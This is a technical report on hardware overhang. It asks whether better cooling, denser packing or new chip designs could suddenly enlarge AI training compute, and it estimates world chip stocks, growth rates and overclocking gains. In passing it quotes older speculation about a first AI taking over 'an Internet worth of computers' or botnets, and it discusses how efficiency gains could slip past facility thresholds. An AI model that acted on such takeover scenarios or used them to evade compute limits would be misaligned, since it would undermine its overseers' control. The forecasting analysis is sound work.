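# Hardware Overhang and Sudden Jumps in Available Compute: Could Cooling, Packing Density or Chip Design Quickly Enlarge AI Training Capacity?

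## What is a hardware overhang, and which version is at issue here?

A hardware overhang is existing computing capacity that someone could quickly use for powerful AI. Forecasters use the idea to debate how abruptly AI might advance, because repurposing existing capacity is much faster than making new chips and constructing new buildings. Most writing on the subject concerns chips that could run powerful AI once someone writes the software. This report is about a different possibility, that better cooling, denser packing or new chip designs could get far more computing from the chips and data centers now in use. The world's capacity to train AI models might then jump without the construction of new sites.

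### Where the idea came from

The reasoning goes back at least to 2010, when Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* examined an argument made by several prominent AI researchers. They had argued that cheap hardware will soon match the human brain, that the software will probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. The second step is weak, because having cheap hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software.

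Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the conference talk, used the phrase "hardware overhang" for what happens if the software comes late. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will appear about as soon as some project can afford a big enough machine. The system will use most of that machine, leaving little room for more copies, so growth from there can go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows. If software is the bottleneck, chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight, and by the time they find it, the available machines can run many copies of the system, or one copy very fast. Sandberg concluded that it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", where a singularity is a runaway improvement of AI by AI.

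The philosopher Nick Bostrom then included the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on advanced AI. He described an overhang as the case in which, when human-level software arrives, "enough computing power may already be available to run vast numbers of copies". He also sorted the ways of getting more hardware by how long they take. In the short term, buyers can get more computing power roughly in proportion to what they spend, and cloud services remove the wait for delivery. Somewhat later, buyers bid up the price of installed hardware. Later still, chip factories raise their output and firms build new factories. In a parenthesis about this last stage, Bostrom adds that customized microprocessors might give a one-off boost of "one or two orders of magnitude" (tenfold to a hundredfold), an early hint that the hardware itself might have room for improvement.

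Bostrom also gave the main reason for doubt, which is that the first human-level system might come out of a large project running on expensive supercomputers that nobody can scale up cheaply. The leading developers already buy AI chips in enormous numbers, so this looks closer to the present situation than a clever program running on a modest machine while plenty of other hardware sits idle.

### What the capacity is waiting for

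AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, gives the standard definition of a hardware overhang as a situation in which, by the time someone has written the software for powerful AI, a great deal of existing hardware "can be diverted" to running it. If there were one powerful system, there would then probably be many. The page also describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while.

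*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, reports that the term has no consensus definition and recommends that writers avoid it or define it each time. When its author asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition useless. A reply under the post explains that very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement means nothing until one specifies the methods. The post proposes instead that an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". This definition is about training new systems, whereas Bostrom and AI Impacts had in mind running finished ones.

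A good deal of the confusion clears up if one asks what the capacity is waiting for.

Existing hardware may be capable of more than current software can achieve with it. *Measuring hardware overhang* compared older and newer chess programs and found that modern algorithms were worth two orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. Chips from an earlier decade could have played much stronger chess if anyone had known how to program them to do so.

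The hardware may instead become available through a change of owner or purpose. AI Impacts' word "diverted" suggests this, as does a passage quoted in the blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) about the first AI finding "an Internet worth of computers to take over". Bostrom mentions botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. A more ordinary and current example is a company that moves chips from answering customers' questions to training its next model.

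The remaining possibility is that better engineering could add capacity without new algorithms or machines taken from other users. The same chips could run faster, or the same building and power supply could support more chips or better ones. We call the extra training compute an *intensity gain*. Gains from cooling, packing and chip design all belong in this category. Evidence about the other kinds of slack, such as the chess result, does not show what a better pump or a cooler chip could do for a data center.

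### The units

*Compute* is arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The compute a training run uses is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. A chip with twice that peak speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

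Real training never reaches a chip's peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Model FLOP utilization* (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into useful model computation.

The other terms concern electricity and heat, which are closely linked because almost all the power that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A chip's *thermal design power* is the sustained heat output, in watts, that its cooling must be able to remove. The most powerful version of the H100 has a thermal design power of 700 watts. *Rack density* is the electrical power, in kilowatts, that one rack (a cabinet of servers) draws. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, so the ideal is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.25, for every watt that reaches the computers, the site uses another quarter of a watt for cooling,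 power conversion and other overhead.

### Two identities

Two formulas tie these quantities together. Both hold by definition, so any error lies in the numbers that people put into them. The first describes a training run:

> **Run identity:** training compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × MFU × time

Running 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent model FLOP utilization (MFU) provides roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10⁴ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip × 0.4 × about 7.8 million seconds). Extending the run to 180 days would double the compute, just as doubling the number of chips would, so hardware gains matter most to developers who can't or won't wait.

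The second formula describes a building:

> **Site identity:** computing rate = (site power ÷ PUE) × share of computer power reaching accelerators × peak operations per joule × MFU

A joule is one watt for one second, so power multiplied by operations per joule gives operations per second. Suppose the 10,000 chips are in a site that draws 12.5 megawatts at a PUE of 1.25. Ten megawatts reach the computers. If 70 percent of that goes to the accelerators and the rest to ordinary processors, networking and fans, the accelerators get 7 megawatts, exactly enough for 10,000 chips at 700 watts each. An H100 at that power performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at peak. At 40 percent MFU, the site delivers 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which over 90 days gives the same 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

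Cooling affects several of these quantities. A more efficient cooling plant lowers PUE. Liquid cooling inside the servers can replace many of their fans, and because those fans count as part of the computers in PUE, the saving appears in the share of power that reaches accelerators. Better cooling may also let a chip sustain a higher speed, which raises the rate per chip in the run identity. But a chip pushed past its rated speed usually does fewer operations per joule, which can lower the compute total in the site identity.

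Denser packing raises the number of chips that fit in a building. The number of chips is a term in the run identity, but the site identity has no term for floor space. Where electricity is the limit, there would be no power for extra racks, so density can help only indirectly, for example if shorter links between chips save some power or reduce some of the waiting that lowers MFU.

A new chip design changes the peak rate per chip and the peak operations per joule. It also requires replacing the old chips, so only the building and its power supply stay fixed.

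Most terms in the site identity have hard limits. PUE cannot fall below 1, and neither the accelerators' share of power nor MFU can exceed 1. In the example site, a perfect PUE and a perfect accelerator share would together multiply the computing rate by a little under 1.8. Perfect MFU, which no one will achieve, would raise the combined multiplier to about 4.5. Operations per joule is not near any comparable limit. So with site power held fixed, a gain on the scale of Bostrom's tenfold to hundredfold would have to come mostly from the chips.

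### The argument for a sudden jump

The worry about intensity gains comes down to three premises:

1. Large gains are available from chips and buildings that already exist.
2. Operators could make those gains quickly, before governments had time to notice and respond.
3. Rules tied to present facilities would miss them.

There is an old objection to the claim that large gains are available. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant doubted that cheap sources of improvement would be "still sitting untouched" if exploiting them took no advanced AI. The discussion also includes the point that an overhang is a one-off, which nobody can spend twice. The objection seems stronger for data centers than for Bostrom's hypothetical AI, because their owners pay for every watt and have had good reason to look for waste. It isn't decisive, though.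 An invention may be new, and a refit that makes no commercial sense while new sites are easy to build could start to pay if a shortage or a legal cap made them hard to build. (Some people run a related argument in the other direction and hold that building at full speed now keeps an overhang from forming.)

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* gives rough estimates of the delays in different routes to better AI. Software improvements take days to months. New chip technology takes months because chip factories have to adopt it and then produce a stock of chips. New factories take years. The paper's list does not include refitting a working data center, but that is physical work, and Bostrom also expected growth that depends on construction to lag behind growth that depends on code.

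The premise about rules depends on *facility thresholds*, which are legal or treaty limits on a site's power, chip count or computing rate. One of these measures can change without the others. If an operator replaces every chip in a building with one that does twice the work on the same electricity, the computing rate doubles while the power draw and chip count stay the same. Bostrom's book also raises the general concern. *Superintelligence 27*, a later post from the same reading group, lists "less possibility of constraining how much hardware an AI can reach" among the costs of a larger overhang.

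The argument works only if a single improvement is both large and fast. A tenfold improvement that takes five years and a 20 percent improvement that takes a month do not show that a tenfold improvement is possible in a month.

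## How much AI compute exists, and how large must an increase be to count as a jump?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined peak speed of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. At that rate, a 30 percent improvement equals about three months of ordinary growth. That would hardly change a forecast of AI progress, but it could matter a great deal for a rule with a fixed numerical threshold.

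### The world's stock of AI chips

The best public count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks trends in AI. It converts chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Most other chips are also twice as fast in 8-bit, so the choice between the two formats usually makes little difference to the count.

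Chips take time to install, so fewer are running than chipmakers have sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

The usual estimate of growth in AI computing capacity is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The trend line is for compute sold each quarter, not for the accumulated stock. If sales grow steadily, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, but if sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while.

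Growth has slowed since 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the 2023 figure at roughly sixfold, so the 3.3 average combines one year of unusually fast growth with years of slower growth. They also mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

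The stock has grown as one would expect after such a change. It tripled in 2025, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 2.6-fold growth over a more recent year. If it grows about 2.6-fold in 2026, the total sold will reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. An annual growth factor of 2.5 is better than 3.3 for judging a gain that arrives now.

### How good the numbers are

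Nobody publishes a full count of AI chips, so estimates rely mostly on financial figures. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits Nvidia's reported revenue among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each share by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive later said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. The paper's estimates were 4.3 million, about 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million, about 15 percent too low.

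Other chipmakers' output is harder to estimate. For Google's TPUs, You and colleagues based their estimate on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. In January 2026 they revised their assumptions about which TPU generations Google had been buying, which raised their estimate of total TPU compute by 36 percent but their estimate of the number of chips by only 5 percent. Their range for Amazon's Trainium2 is 2 to 3 million chips, based largely on two campuses that they sized from satellite images and company statements. Epoch AI calls its own ranges for the number of chips Huawei has made "relatively unprincipled".

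Most of the database's 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds to about 1.5 times the central estimate. Each interval covers one chip model in one quarter, and some of the errors should cancel in the world total. Growth rates are also more reliable than totals, because estimates that are always 20 percent too low still give the right growth rate.

A more basic problem is that the database would not capture gains from better cooling or packing, because it multiplies chips sold by the speed on each chip's specification sheet. If every operator installed better cooling and ran its chips 20 percent faster, the total would not change. A new chip design would show up once it sold, though. We can use the figures to estimate how much compute a gain from cooling or packing would add, but not to tell whether one has happened.

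### The largest sites and companies

The largest known AI data center is the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI puts it at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. The compute and power figures are fairly consistent with Amazon's statement that it would have a million Trainium2 chips online by the end of 2025. Each chip is worth about two-thirds of an H100, which makes about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Each has a thermal design power of 500 watts, and a site typically draws about twice the total for its chips, which makes a gigawatt. But Epoch AI elsewhere gives around 500,000 H100-equivalents for the same campus at the end of 2025, so published estimates differ by about a third even for the best-known site.

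| End of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| World, sold | 20 | |
| World, running | 12 to 16 | |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.7 |
| New Carlisle campus | 0.5 to 0.7 | |

The company figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover all the compute each developer used, including rented compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of theirs.

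Single sites grow in bursts; New Carlisle, for example, doubled in the second half of 2025. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) plans to expand its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice the higher estimate for New Carlisle. More large sites are coming. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports an International Energy Agency count of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of about half a gigawatt each, or half of New Carlisle's capacity.

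One such site is already enough for a very large training run. Our World in Data, using Epoch's records, puts the highest training compute estimated for any model so far at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the run identity, 700,000 H100-equivalents working in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent MFU would do that much computation in about 39 days. Yet New Carlisle has only about 3.5 percent of the compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

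### Converting a gain into months

A gain is easier to judge as a stretch of time. If the stock grows by a factor of *G* each year, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of *G* to the power *t*/12. Setting that equal to a one-off gain of factor *g* and solving for *t* gives:

> **Months of ordinary growth** = 12 × ln(*g*) ÷ ln(*G*)

The answer is how far ahead of schedule the gain would put the world. It depends on the growth rate, though not very sensitively:

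| One-off gain | At 3.3-fold a year (average since 2022) | At 2.5-fold a year (since 2024) | At 4-fold a year (OpenAI's recent growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2.6 months | 3.4 months | 2.3 months |
| 2-fold | 7 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 23 months | 30 months | 20 months |

If Bostrom's tenfold boost from customized chips came all at once, it would thus be a very large jump, equal to two and a half years of growth at the current rate. A 30 percent gain would equal a little over three months of growth, roughly the difference between a fast and a slow installation schedule.

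Even that three-month lead would last in full only if the gain also applied to future chips. Suppose better cooling adds 30 percent to the performance of every chip now in use, but chips sold from now on would have had equally good cooling anyway. A year later the stock would be 2.8 times its original size instead of 2.5 times, a lead of 12 percent, or a month and a half. After two years the lead would be under three weeks, because the old chips would be a small part of the total.

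The speed of the gain also matters. A 30 percent gain spread over a year would raise annual growth from 2.5-fold to 3.25-fold, about the average since 2022. A doubling spread over a year would raise it to fivefold. AI compute grew by roughly that much in 2023 without a breakthrough in cooling or packing, mainly because Nvidia sold far more chips.

Any cutoff for a "jump" is a convention, but that history suggests that a worldwide increase stands out from the trend if it about doubles total compute within a few months. A doubling in one quarter, on top of ordinary purchases, would fit a full year's growth into three months. A one-time gain of 30 percent in a quarter would be only slightly faster than the pace of 2023.

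The result also depends on what one measures. Li found that capacity for agentic inference (running finished models on long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold a year, while peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, a doubling equals only five and a half months of growth. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a doubling of training compute equals a little under six months of growth.

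### One company's jump and the world's

A company's or site's compute can jump while the world's total changes little. If OpenAI doubled the output of all its chips overnight, its gain would equal six months of growth at its recent rate. The world's running compute would rise by 10 to 15 percent, or one to two months' growth. Doubling the output of the New Carlisle site would add about two weeks' growth to the world's total.

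A company's total compute can also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal added no chips to the world's stock. A single supplier's shipments can also jump. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* describes one quarter of 2026 in which the number of chips shipped rose by about 65 percent and their combined computing power doubled, because the newer chips were faster. The extra million H100-equivalents was 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, or less than three weeks' growth in that total.

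A sudden increase in one developer's capacity therefore doesn't show that anyone has found a new technique. But a new technique could spread quickly. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five adopted a technique that raised their capacity by 30 percent, the world total would rise by 21 percent, even if nobody else used it.

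### Trends and fixed limits

Unlike a trend, a facility threshold stays fixed unless lawmakers change it. If a rule required a permit for any site above 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 20 percent gain would take a site with 85,000 to 102,000, putting it over the limit. The addition would be less than a tenth of a percent of the world's stock, too small to matter in a forecast of global compute.

If the rule counts chips or megawatts instead, the same site could do a fifth more work and stay legal. Computing capacity can grow much faster than power. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's data center power rose about 9.5-fold, while its estimated computing capacity rose about 17-fold because of newer chips.

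Where operators are free to build, small gains like this mostly bring forward growth that would have happened anyway. A site that doubles every six months, as New Carlisle briefly did, would cross the hypothetical limit within weeks even without better cooling. The gain matters much more when an operator is trying to stay just under the limit, or when the law forbids it to expand.

Months of growth would stop being a useful measure of a gain if construction and chip purchases halted. As *G* falls toward 1, ln(*G*) falls toward zero and the number of months rises without bound. With growth of 10 percent a year, a 30 percent gain would be worth 33 months instead of three. With no growth, ordinary purchases would never supply that gain, and it would make more sense to compare it with the existing stock or with whatever limit the parties had agreed. The gain also wouldn't fade, since no new chips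 would arrive to dilute it.

Chips already sold but not yet running would matter in the same way. Installing all of them at the end of 2025 would have raised the world's running compute by 25 to 67 percent, based on Epoch AI's figures. If a halt stopped purchases but allowed installation, this increase would come before any from better cooling.

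## How much faster can an existing chip run if it is cooled better?

Better cooling alone makes most installed AI chips only slightly faster, because the manufacturer's cap on each chip's power draw usually limits speed, and heat rarely does. Raising that cap makes a chip faster, but the extra power needed for each gain in speed rises steeply.

### Where the heat comes from

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a little electric charge, and the energy ends up as heat. Transistors also leak some current while they are off, and the leakage grows as the chip warms. Price, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing performance-per-watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing*, give the standard formula, which in simplified form is:

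> **Chip power** ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency + leakage

Frequency is how many times the chip's clock ticks per second. Capacitance is the amount of charge the circuits hold at a given voltage, and activity is the share of the circuits that switch during a typical tick. Activity depends on the job and even on the data. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) found in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* that running a calculation on random numbers instead of constant ones could raise a chip's power by up to 100 watts.

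Voltage matters so much because, beyond some point, a faster clock needs a higher voltage. A signal has to get through the longest chain of transistors on its route within one clock tick, and transistors switch faster at a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency. A 10 percent faster clock then takes 33 percent more power, and doubling the power raises the clock speed by only 26 percent.

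In *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026) tested four Nvidia GPU models, including the H100, on molecular simulations and a stress test. Power rose linearly with clock frequency up to a transition point, then more steeply. Below that point, a faster clock saves energy because the chip draws some baseline power at any speed, and finishing a job sooner means drawing it for less time. Manufacturers set the default speed well above that point, though, so slowing a chip down from its default usually improved the work done per joule.

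To isolate the effect of temperature, Price and colleagues water-cooled an Nvidia K20, a GPU from 2012, and ran a radio-astronomy program on it at a fixed clock speed. The chip did 13.5 billion operations per joule at 30 °C and 12.4 billion at 90 °C, so cooling it by 60 degrees saved about 8 percent of the power. The chip ran no faster because the clock was fixed. Using the saved power to raise the clock speed would have made it between about 3 percent faster (if voltage had to rise in proportion) and 9 percent faster (if voltage could stay the same).

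### What more power buys

Nvidia's Blackwell generation is a convenient test because it was announced with closely related chips at three power levels. Nvidia (2026) lists the 1,000-watt and 1,200-watt versions in its datasheet. The figures for the 700-watt B100 come from *Comparing NVIDIA Blackwell Configurations* (2024), in which AMAX, a server builder, copied an earlier Nvidia table. Both tables give speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips some of the multiplications. Ordinary dense arithmetic runs at half those speeds. AMD's MI350X and MI355X provide a second comparison.

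| Chip | Maximum power | Peak dense 16-bit speed | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B100 | 700 W | 1.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.50 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 W | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.25 |
| Nvidia B200 in the GB200 | 1,200 W | 2.50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.08 |
| AMD MI350X | 1,000 W | 2.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.31 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 W | 2.52 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.80 |

Increasing power by 43 percent, from 700 to 1,000 watts, raises speed by 29 percent. Adding another 200 watts increases power by 20 percent and speed by 11 percent. Each of those 200 watts adds 1.25 trillion operations per second, half the B100's average per watt.

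Cooling does not explain the whole difference. CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs, Promised To 'Unlock Breakthroughs' In GenAI* reports that the 1,200-watt version needs liquid cooling. But Nvidia sells the 1,000-watt B200 in air-cooled servers, so two-thirds of the speed difference between the slowest and fastest versions is between two air-cooled products, the B100 and the B200. Existing server designs limited the B100 to 700 watts. Lockwood's reference page on the B200 describes the B100 as a drop-in replacement that would let server makers reuse H100 designs without reworking the power supply or cooling.

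The 1,200-watt version also has slightly more memory, a different host processor and fast links to 71 other GPUs instead of seven. Nvidia's table doesn't list clock speeds or the number of working cores, and the company may put its best chips in the most expensive product.

AMD's MI350X and MI355X make a cleaner comparison because they have the same number of compute units and the same memory. The MI350X has a top clock of 2.2 GHz and the MI355X 2.4 GHz, which accounts for the entire 9 percent difference in peak speed. The faster chip takes 40 percent more power, while the cube law predicts about 30 percent.

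However, peak figures understate the benefit because they are calculated at a chip's top clock speed. The newsletter SemiAnalysis notes that neither AMD's nor Nvidia's chips can hold that speed in real work, because they don't get enough power. It expected the MI355X's practical lead to exceed 10 percent. SemiAccurate's *AMD's MI350 Is A Big Iterative Advance* (2025) put the lead closer to 20 percent for a whole system.

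Measurements on the H100 support the higher figure. Ujeniya and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications on 16 H100s and 16 H200s (the same processor with faster memory) at different power limits. Between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts made the calculation about 10 percent faster, so 40 percent more power gave about 21 percent more speed. The test used double-precision arithmetic, which AI training rarely needs, but it kept the chips' arithmetic units about as busy as any workload can.

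### Getting back lost speed

A chip adjusts its clock many times a second. If it gets too hot or reaches its power limit, it throttles, meaning it lowers its frequency and voltage. Good cooling prevents throttling from heat, but it does little about throttling from the power limit, apart from slightly reducing the power lost to leakage.

*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of air and liquid cooling. It compares two servers running identical jobs on eight H100s each. One server had liquid-cooled plates on its GPUs and processors, and the other relied on fans. Latif works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment.

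The first test was a two-hour stress test in double precision. The liquid-cooled GPUs stayed between 41 and 50 °C and averaged 54 trillion operations per second each, while the air-cooled ones ran at 54 to 72 °C and averaged 46 trillion. This is the 17 percent advantage reported in the paper's abstract. Both averages are below the H100's rated peak of 67 trillion for this kind of arithmetic, so the better cooling only recovered speed the chip was already rated for.

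The training results were very different. When Latif and colleagues fine-tuned five language models and trained three models that handle video and text, liquid cooling raised the rate of computation by 0.1 to 1.0 percent, averaging 0.3 percent, and training times fell by 0.3 to 5 percent. The largest reductions, 3 and 5 percent, came on two jobs that kept the GPUs only about 60 percent busy, where cooling ought to matter least. The servers had different host processors, which seems a likelier cause than cooling.

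The explanation for the small gains is that the chips weren't throttling in the first place. On the language models, each GPU drew around 440 to 490 watts, far below the 700-watt limit. (The liquid-cooled server as a whole drew about a kilowatt less, mostly because its fans had less to do, but that is a saving for the building and not a faster chip.)

Neither number applies directly to a frontier training run. The fine-tuning jobs ran at only around 4 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, and a well-run frontier run might reach ten times that, so 0.3 percent is probably too low. But 17 percent looks too high, both because the stress test was extreme and because a temperature gap of under 20 degrees would have changed the old K20's power by only 2 or 3 percent. Either the H100 leaks far more current than the K20 did, or something other than temperature differed between the two servers.

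A chip's power draw helps indicate whether better cooling could speed it up. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) ran several image models on Nvidia's B200 and the newer B300. A large transformer, the type of network behind language models, pushed both chips to their power limits. Another network drew 36 percent of the B300's limit because the chip was idle between short bursts of work, so better cooling could not speed that job up.

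Large-scale language-model training tends to behave more like the transformer. *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in such training, found that a newer version of the software that spreads a model across GPUs let the chips run at clock speeds 20 to 25 percent higher without drawing more power. Evidently the chips could already run faster but had been held back by the power limit. Colder water would have made little difference unless that limit had also been raised.

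Uneven cooling causes a separate loss of speed. In most large training runs, the GPUs exchange results at every step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. *Lit Silicon* (2025) found that hotter GPUs delayed cooler ones inside single servers with AMD's MI300X, and that about 200 lines of power-management code recovered up to 6 percent of the speed. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found similar hot spots in clusters of up to 64 GPUs and traced them to where the machines stood. It recommends running the cooler GPUs harder instead of slowing every GPU to match the hottest.

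### Going past the rating

The best evidence for a bigger gain again comes from the K20. Besides cooling the chip, Price and colleagues rewrote its firmware to lower the voltage to 875 millivolts, from a default range of 950–1,062, and raised the clock from 705 to 905 MHz. At 30 °C, the chip ran 28 percent faster and used slightly less power.

That was possible because manufacturers leave a safety margin. They pick a voltage at which even a mediocre chip in a hot room computes correctly, and an owner with a good chip and cold water can use up that margin. But above 70 °C the tuned K20 started giving wrong answers without crashing, and the researchers knew only because they compared its output with that of an ordinary processor. At a slightly higher voltage and 1,005 MHz, it froze. A training run has no reference output to check against, and with tens of thousands of chips, the settings have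 to suit the worst of them.

Modern data center chips also leave owners less to adjust. According to Afzal and colleagues, the H100's standard controls allow power limits from 350 to 700 watts and clocks up to 1.98 GHz. The chip's automatic clock management already uses much of any headroom it has when cool. Going higher would require new firmware, and rewriting the K20's firmware voided its warranty. Nvidia could release such firmware itself, which could lift this limit for a great many chips at once.

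Manufacturers have also been using up the headroom before the chips ship. Nvidia announced its Rubin GPU at 1.8 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports an increase to 2.3 kilowatts, meant to keep the chip ahead of a rival from AMD. Hashrate Index, a trade site, lists both figures as power profiles for Rubin. A buyer who runs it at 2.3 kilowatts has already used most of the gain that better cooling could offer.

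Power delivery is the next obstacle. The voltage regulators next to the chip, the server's power supplies and the cables to the rack all have their own power limits. A server with eight 700-watt GPUs would need another 2.2 kilowatts to run them at 40 percent above their limit, before counting losses in the power supplies. Some servers have room for that, but Nvidia wouldn't have planned the B100 if H100 servers could generally have handled 1,000-watt chips.

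Raising the processor's clock speed doesn't speed up its memory. When Ujeniya and colleagues ran a job that mostly moves data, the H100 reached its full memory bandwidth on about 350 watts, and the memory clock stayed the same at every power limit. Training involves both arithmetic and data movement. If 70 percent of a run's time goes to arithmetic that speeds up with the processor clock, and 30 percent to memory and communication that don't, a 20 percent faster clock makes the whole run 13 percent faster, and a 10 percent faster clock makes it 7 percent faster.

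### Wear and failures

Overclocked chips may also fail sooner. One cause is electromigration, in which electric current slowly pushes metal atoms along a wire until it thins and breaks. More current and more heat both speed this up. In Black's equation, the standard model, 20 percent more current shortens a wire's expected life by about 30 percent, while cooling the wire from 65 to 45 °C makes it four to five times as long with typical textbook values. The wiring in an overclocked chip that stays cold could thus outlast the wiring in a chip running at normal speed in a warm server. Higher voltage does other damage that cooling doesn't offset as easily, notably to the thin insulating layers inside transistors.

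An owner might accept the damage anyway. Commenters on the newsletter Policy Gradients suggested that trading a GPU's lifespan for speed can be rational, since a better GPU will replace it within a few years. They gave no data, but the reasoning seems right, and a developer in a race would have even more reason to make the trade. Under a halt on new chips, owners would instead have reason to protect their GPUs, because they couldn't replace the ones that failed.

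Failures affect a training run long before the chips wear out. Go and colleagues describe a power fault in a single server that made its GPUs more than four times slower and disrupted the entire run. An outright failure is worse, because the run usually has to stop and restart from its last saved state.

Even rare chip failures add up in a large training run. If a run uses 100,000 chips and each fails on average once in ten years, a chip will fail about every 53 minutes. If each failure stops the run for five minutes, the run loses about 9 percent of its time. If overclocking doubled the failure rate, the loss would be about 19 percent, enough to cancel a 10 percent gain in speed. Spare chips and quicker restarts would reduce the loss, but an operator might still have reason to turn down a faster setting that works well on a single server.

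### Liquid nitrogen

Overclocking enthusiasts have used liquid nitrogen to run desktop processors at nearly 9 GHz, about 50% above their rated top speed. They hold that speed only long enough to record it, often with most of the processor's cores switched off, so these records provide almost no evidence about how fast chips could run during months of training.

A more serious idea is to design processors to run permanently at 77 kelvin (−196 °C), the boiling point of nitrogen. At that temperature, transistors leak almost no current and switch faster, and metal wires conduct better. With so little leakage, designers could build transistors that turn on at a much lower voltage. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut that power to a quarter.

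An installed chip can't get that benefit, because its transistors' switching voltage was set at the factory and rises somewhat as the chip gets colder. Cooling would still make the transistors switch faster and leak less. But the K20 was already leaking very little at 30 °C, and cooling it by another 220 degrees would have saved only a watt or two out of about 150.

The refrigeration bill, meanwhile, is enormous. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the work it takes to pump heat from 77 kelvin up to room temperature, around 300 kelvin:

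> **Minimum refrigeration power** = heat removed × (300 − 77) ÷ 77 ≈ 2.9 × heat removed

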